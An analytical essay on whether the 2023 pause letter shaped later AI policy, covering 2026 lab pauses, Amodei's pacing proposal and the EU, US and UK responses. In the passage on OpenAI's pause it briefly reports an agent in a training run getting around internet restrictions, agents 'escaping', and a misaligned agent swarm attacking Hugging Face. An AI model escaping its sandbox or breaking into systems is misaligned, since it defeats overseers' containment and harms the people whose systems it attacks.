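In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His plan begins with giving outside evaluators much the same access as employees, which his company, Anthropic, immediately committed to do. Companies in democracies would then agree, with government help, on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably. Karpf (2026) questioned in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race.

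Amodei did not want training to stop, and he wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive or cheat to any significant degree, so he thought researchers would have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. That is a good reply to anyone who wanted the pause mainly for alignment research. But FLI also wanted time for governments to set up regulators, audits and ways of tracking compute, and governments could have done that without better models to study.

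Two companies did stop some of their work that autumn.

| | Length | Who stopped | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter's request | At least six months | All key actors | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| OpenAI, from 20 September 2026 | 11 days | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | At least six weeks | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model |

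*OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped because an agent in a training run had got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. It was OpenAI's second training pause in two months. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI resumed on 1 October. The company had paused to make repairs, no rival took part, and there was no agreed method for outsiders to check the pause.

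Anthropic's delay is closer in spirit to the letter, because no incident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of its next model. Anthropic had also begun working with embedded evaluators, who could in principle confirm such a delay. But six weeks is less than a quarter of the six months the letter called for, and again no competitor joined.

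The delay may also have little effect on how fast AI advances, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland reported that, according to the AI Futures Project's model, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. The group expects that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, objected to judging Anthropic by the training delay alone, since it was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

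The usual objection to a longer pause is that it would help China. In his November essay, Amodei called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-month pause by American labs alone would usually erase at least half of that lead.

The objection is weaker against the pause that FLI requested, because Chinese labs would have had to stop too. That would have required an agreement with Beijing and a way to check that both sides kept it. Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. The White House has so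 far taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would not reveal whether either side had stopped training.

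## Did the letter cause the policies that followed?

A policy can resemble FLI's demands without having been influenced by the letter. Alarm at GPT-4's release could have prompted both FLI and governments to act, and both could have drawn on the expert consensus that FLI acknowledged in its April brief. Evidence of influence would have to show that the letter led officials to do something they would not otherwise have done, or to do it sooner.

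### What the organisers and signatories wanted

Max Tegmark, FLI's president and a physicist at MIT, discussed the letter's effects six months later in an interview, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023). He said he had never expected an immediate pause. He thought many people were anxious about AI but feared being called Luddites, and his main goal was to make them feel safe discussing whether to slow down. He credited the letter with Senate hearings and a shift in opinion polls, one of which had just found that two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause.

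Tegmark was already describing a similar aim in April, when China Daily (2023) quoted him as saying that a key goal was "to mainstream the conversation about policymaking and regulation". So he doesn't seem to have redefined the aim only after the letter's main request failed, though he would have had a reason to. His evidence that the letter succeeded is weaker. A Senate committee had held a hearing on AI before the letter made headlines, and its chairman planned more. A September poll also can't separate the effect of the letter from that of millions of people trying ChatGPT.

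Axios similarly judged that month that FLI had failed to win a pause but might be succeeding in a longer effort to persuade the world to slow AI down, because the letter had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"* (2023) gave the letter less credit, concluding that it had started a discussion but had not led to serious plans for a pause.

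Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician who signed the letter, defended it in Analytics India Magazine's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure*. He said the signatories had put safety and risk on the public agenda, and had proposed six months only "for concreteness, to get the discussion going". Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor who also signed, thought politicians could now discuss AI's harms more freely.

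In the spring of 2023, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses, plus nearly every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails and got 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. The respondents wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public, and most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears.

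The students acknowledged a very small sample and "unabashed sampling bias". Only about a quarter of the people they emailed contributed, and those who did may have been unusually keen to explain their reservations. The interviews also took place after the letter had become famous and the labs had kept training, so respondents may have remembered their hopes as lower than they were. The study still supports Tegmark's and Häggström's claim that many supporters wanted attention more than a pause, but it can't show whether the attention changed any policy.

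### Traces in official records

The clearest official response came from twelve members of the European Parliament (2023), who published *A call to action on very powerful AI* in April 2023. They represented five political groups and included the AI Act's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache. They "took note" of FLI's letter and shared some of its concerns, but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements". They agreed with what they called its core message, that rapid progress in AI needed significant political attention. This was a generous reading, since the letter's main request was a pause, which the twelve did not endorse.

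They promised to add rules to the AI Act specifically for foundation models, another term for general-purpose models. They also asked Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and President Biden to convene a global summit on AI. The final Act includes such rules, and a summit took place that November, although Britain convened it.

The lawmakers' reply is good evidence that they had read the letter and found it useful, but weaker evidence that it changed their plans. They wrote that the arrival of powerful AI and the public's wide access to it had made them reflect on their work. The Council's version of the law already had provisions on general-purpose AI, and Euractiv reported in mid-March 2023, before the letter appeared, that Benifei and Tudorache were proposing obligations for such models. When the lawmakers replied, a parliamentary committee hoped to agree on its position by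 26 April, according to The Next Web.

FLI had been lobbying for the EU AI Act to cover general-purpose systems since 2021. If FLI influenced the Act's rules on those systems, it more likely did so through its earlier lobbying than through the letter. The letter may still have made it easier for members of the European Parliament from rival parties to support stricter rules together.

On 30 March, a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the letter. "We have seen the letter", she replied, according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. She announced nothing new, but said that a "comprehensive process" on AI was under way and that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October, already addressed a number of the challenges the letter raised.

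Officials gave other reasons for the executive order when Biden signed it in October. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, reported that Biden thought the government had been late to deal with social media. He had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and had heard how three seconds of someone's voice could be turned into a fake conversation. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, added that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain had given Biden more to worry about. Labour and civil rights groups were also pressing the White House. The fakes led Biden to prioritise labelling and watermarking, so that part of the order has a documented explanation that doesn't involve FLI.

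The part of the order closest to FLI's demands made developers report large training runs, and fake images don't explain that requirement. Politico reported in December 2023 that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had played a key role in drafting the order and had recommended such a requirement. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* gives the broader movement concerned about AI catastrophe some credit for shaping Biden's policy. FLI belongs to that movement, but so do many researchers and funders who were advising officials before the letter.

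The British evidence is mixed. The UK government announced its Foundation Model Taskforce in a defence and foreign policy review, which RUSI's *How Refreshing?* dates to 13 March 2023. That was nine days before the letter's date and a day before GPT-4's release. The IET, an engineering institution, reported that the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, stayed on when it became the AI Safety Institute.

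But when ministers funded the taskforce in April, they mainly wanted "sovereign" British capabilities and better public services, with AI safety as a further aim. By November the taskforce's successor was testing models for dangerous capabilities. The letter could have contributed to this change of purpose, though not to the decision to create the taskforce.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) records how Matt Clifford, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit, explained its timing to MPs. He said that the most powerful systems had surprised their own creators. Developers were expected to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much as GPT-4, and nobody could predict what those models would be able to do. His reasoning is close to the letter's, but anyone who followed the industry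 could have reached the same conclusion.

### Rival causes

So much happened in the spring of 2023 that the order of events alone proves little.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 13 March 2023 | Britain announces its Foundation Model Taskforce |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Date of the pause letter |
| 16 May | OpenAI's Sam Altman tells a Senate panel that a new agency should license powerful models |
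| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | AI scientists and executives publish a statement on extinction risk |
| 7 June | Britain announces the summit |

The strongest rival explanation is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 prompted both the letter and the policies. Governments could have set up the new safety institutes in direct response to these products, although *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* treats the institutes as a sign that fear of losing control drives state policy. The paper also warns that greater concern among researchers and the public does not necessarily change policy.

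The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement is a more plausible cause of some decisions than the pause letter. In a single sentence, it called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, though none of them had signed the pause letter. Sunak responded publicly within days, and von der Leyen quoted the sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament that September. Jean-Pierre had given the pause letter far less weight.

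Tegmark could reply that the letter had made such a statement respectable two months earlier. That is plausible, and it would mean the letter contributed indirectly to what followed. But Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most respected researchers, had also left Google in May to speak freely about AI's risks, and his warning may have mattered more to other scientists.

The AI companies had direct access to ministers. *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025) begins its account of the British institute with the three chief executives arriving at Downing Street. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to existential threats and, according to the UK government (2023), agreed to work closely with the taskforce. In the United States, the executive order built on the companies' voluntary commitments. The companies also resisted regulation. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had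 lobbied EU officials to keep general-purpose models out of the AI Act's high-risk category. This lobbying helps explain why governments adopted testing and reporting more readily than licences or liability.

### The view that the letter did harm

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the letter had hurt its own cause. He told Axios that its authors were "virtue signaling" by claiming that only they cared about humanity, and had lost credibility with the developers whose help they needed. Hoffman had a commercial interest in continued development, but later events partly support him. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), thought the lab employees' statement of July 2026 drew so many signatures partly because it asked for the means of "pacing" AI and avoided words such as "pause". An OpenAI employee who signed it called it the first letter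 of its sort "that I find meaningfully reasonable". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause".

But the letter also had audiences other than developers. Some of the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had signed to reach regulators, and the members of the European Parliament took the letter seriously but rejected its tone. One signatory, Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia, hoped it would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. He admitted that nobody could know whether they would otherwise have moved faster.

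Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected in March 2023 that the letter drew attention to speculative dangers and away from harms already occurring. They thought people relying on inaccurate AI tools was a more immediate problem than the floods of propaganda described in the letter. They also thought that treating AI like a nuclear material to be contained would benefit the large companies. According to *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), virtually all critics of that year's open letters complained that the letters neglected current harms. Computer Weekly reported similar complaints from experts before the Bletchley summit, when most of the British taskforce's money was going towards frontier risks.

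The best reply is that attention to one kind of risk need not reduce attention to the other. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2025 that reading about existential risk did not make people less concerned about immediate harms. Policymakers also still addressed those harms. Biden's order covered civil rights and consumer protection, and Clifford told MPs that the summit had treated bias and election interference as safety problems. The criticism has more force against the British taskforce's budget than against the letter, because spending on one kind of risk is more likely to leave less for the other.

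The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, argued against the pause itself in June 2026. It wrote that three years after the letter, humans were still around and American unemployment was only 4.3%. It argued that a moratorium would work only if every major government and company obeyed it, that each would have strong reasons to cheat, and that enforcement would require surveillance of computing worldwide.

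The first point is weak, because the letter warned of a growing risk and did not predict extinction within three years. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems the month after the article appeared. On enforcement, Tegmark argued in 2023 that giant computing centres are few and visible from space, and that Beijing has its own reasons to stop a Chinese company from building something it can't control. That answers part of the worry about detection, but it doesn't explain what would make a powerful government comply, which the group considers the real obstacle. The enforcement objection applies to a global pause but not to most of the letter's seven governance measures, since a single government can require audits or fund safety research by itself.

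### Did the letter lead to the labs' calls to slow down?

By the summer of 2026 leading developers were calling for something closer to what FLI had wanted, but few people gave the letter credit. Amodei linked to it in September only to dismiss the idea of a pause at that time. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. Altman called that attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and later said that the industry might have to pace AI development. The Internet Governance Project described a June statement by Anthropic as a revival of the 2023 call, but it was comparing the ideas, not claiming to know what had persuaded Anthropic.

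Public opinion had other causes. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a post warning about superintelligence, it passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared this with 6.1 million views for a similar resignation post in 2024. He attributed the difference largely to timing, because a majority of Americans had turned against data centres early in 2026. His list of earlier warnings does not include FLI's letter, though it covers only people who worked at AI companies. He also pointed out that ideas can spread simply because people keep hearing them. If so, the letter may have helped make its ideas familiar, even though nobody now traces that familiarity back to it.

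Drafts and correspondence would provide better evidence than anyone's recollection. In Brussels, researchers could compare the Parliament's working texts from just before and just after 22 March 2023, and look for changes that negotiators attributed to FLI in their emails. In Washington, Biden's presidential records generally become open to freedom-of-information requests in January 2030, and could show who first proposed the reporting rules and which documents they cited. For public opinion, the most useful evidence would be polls that used the same question twice, first in the roughly two weeks between GPT-4's release and the letter, and again between the letter and Hinton's resignation on 1 May.
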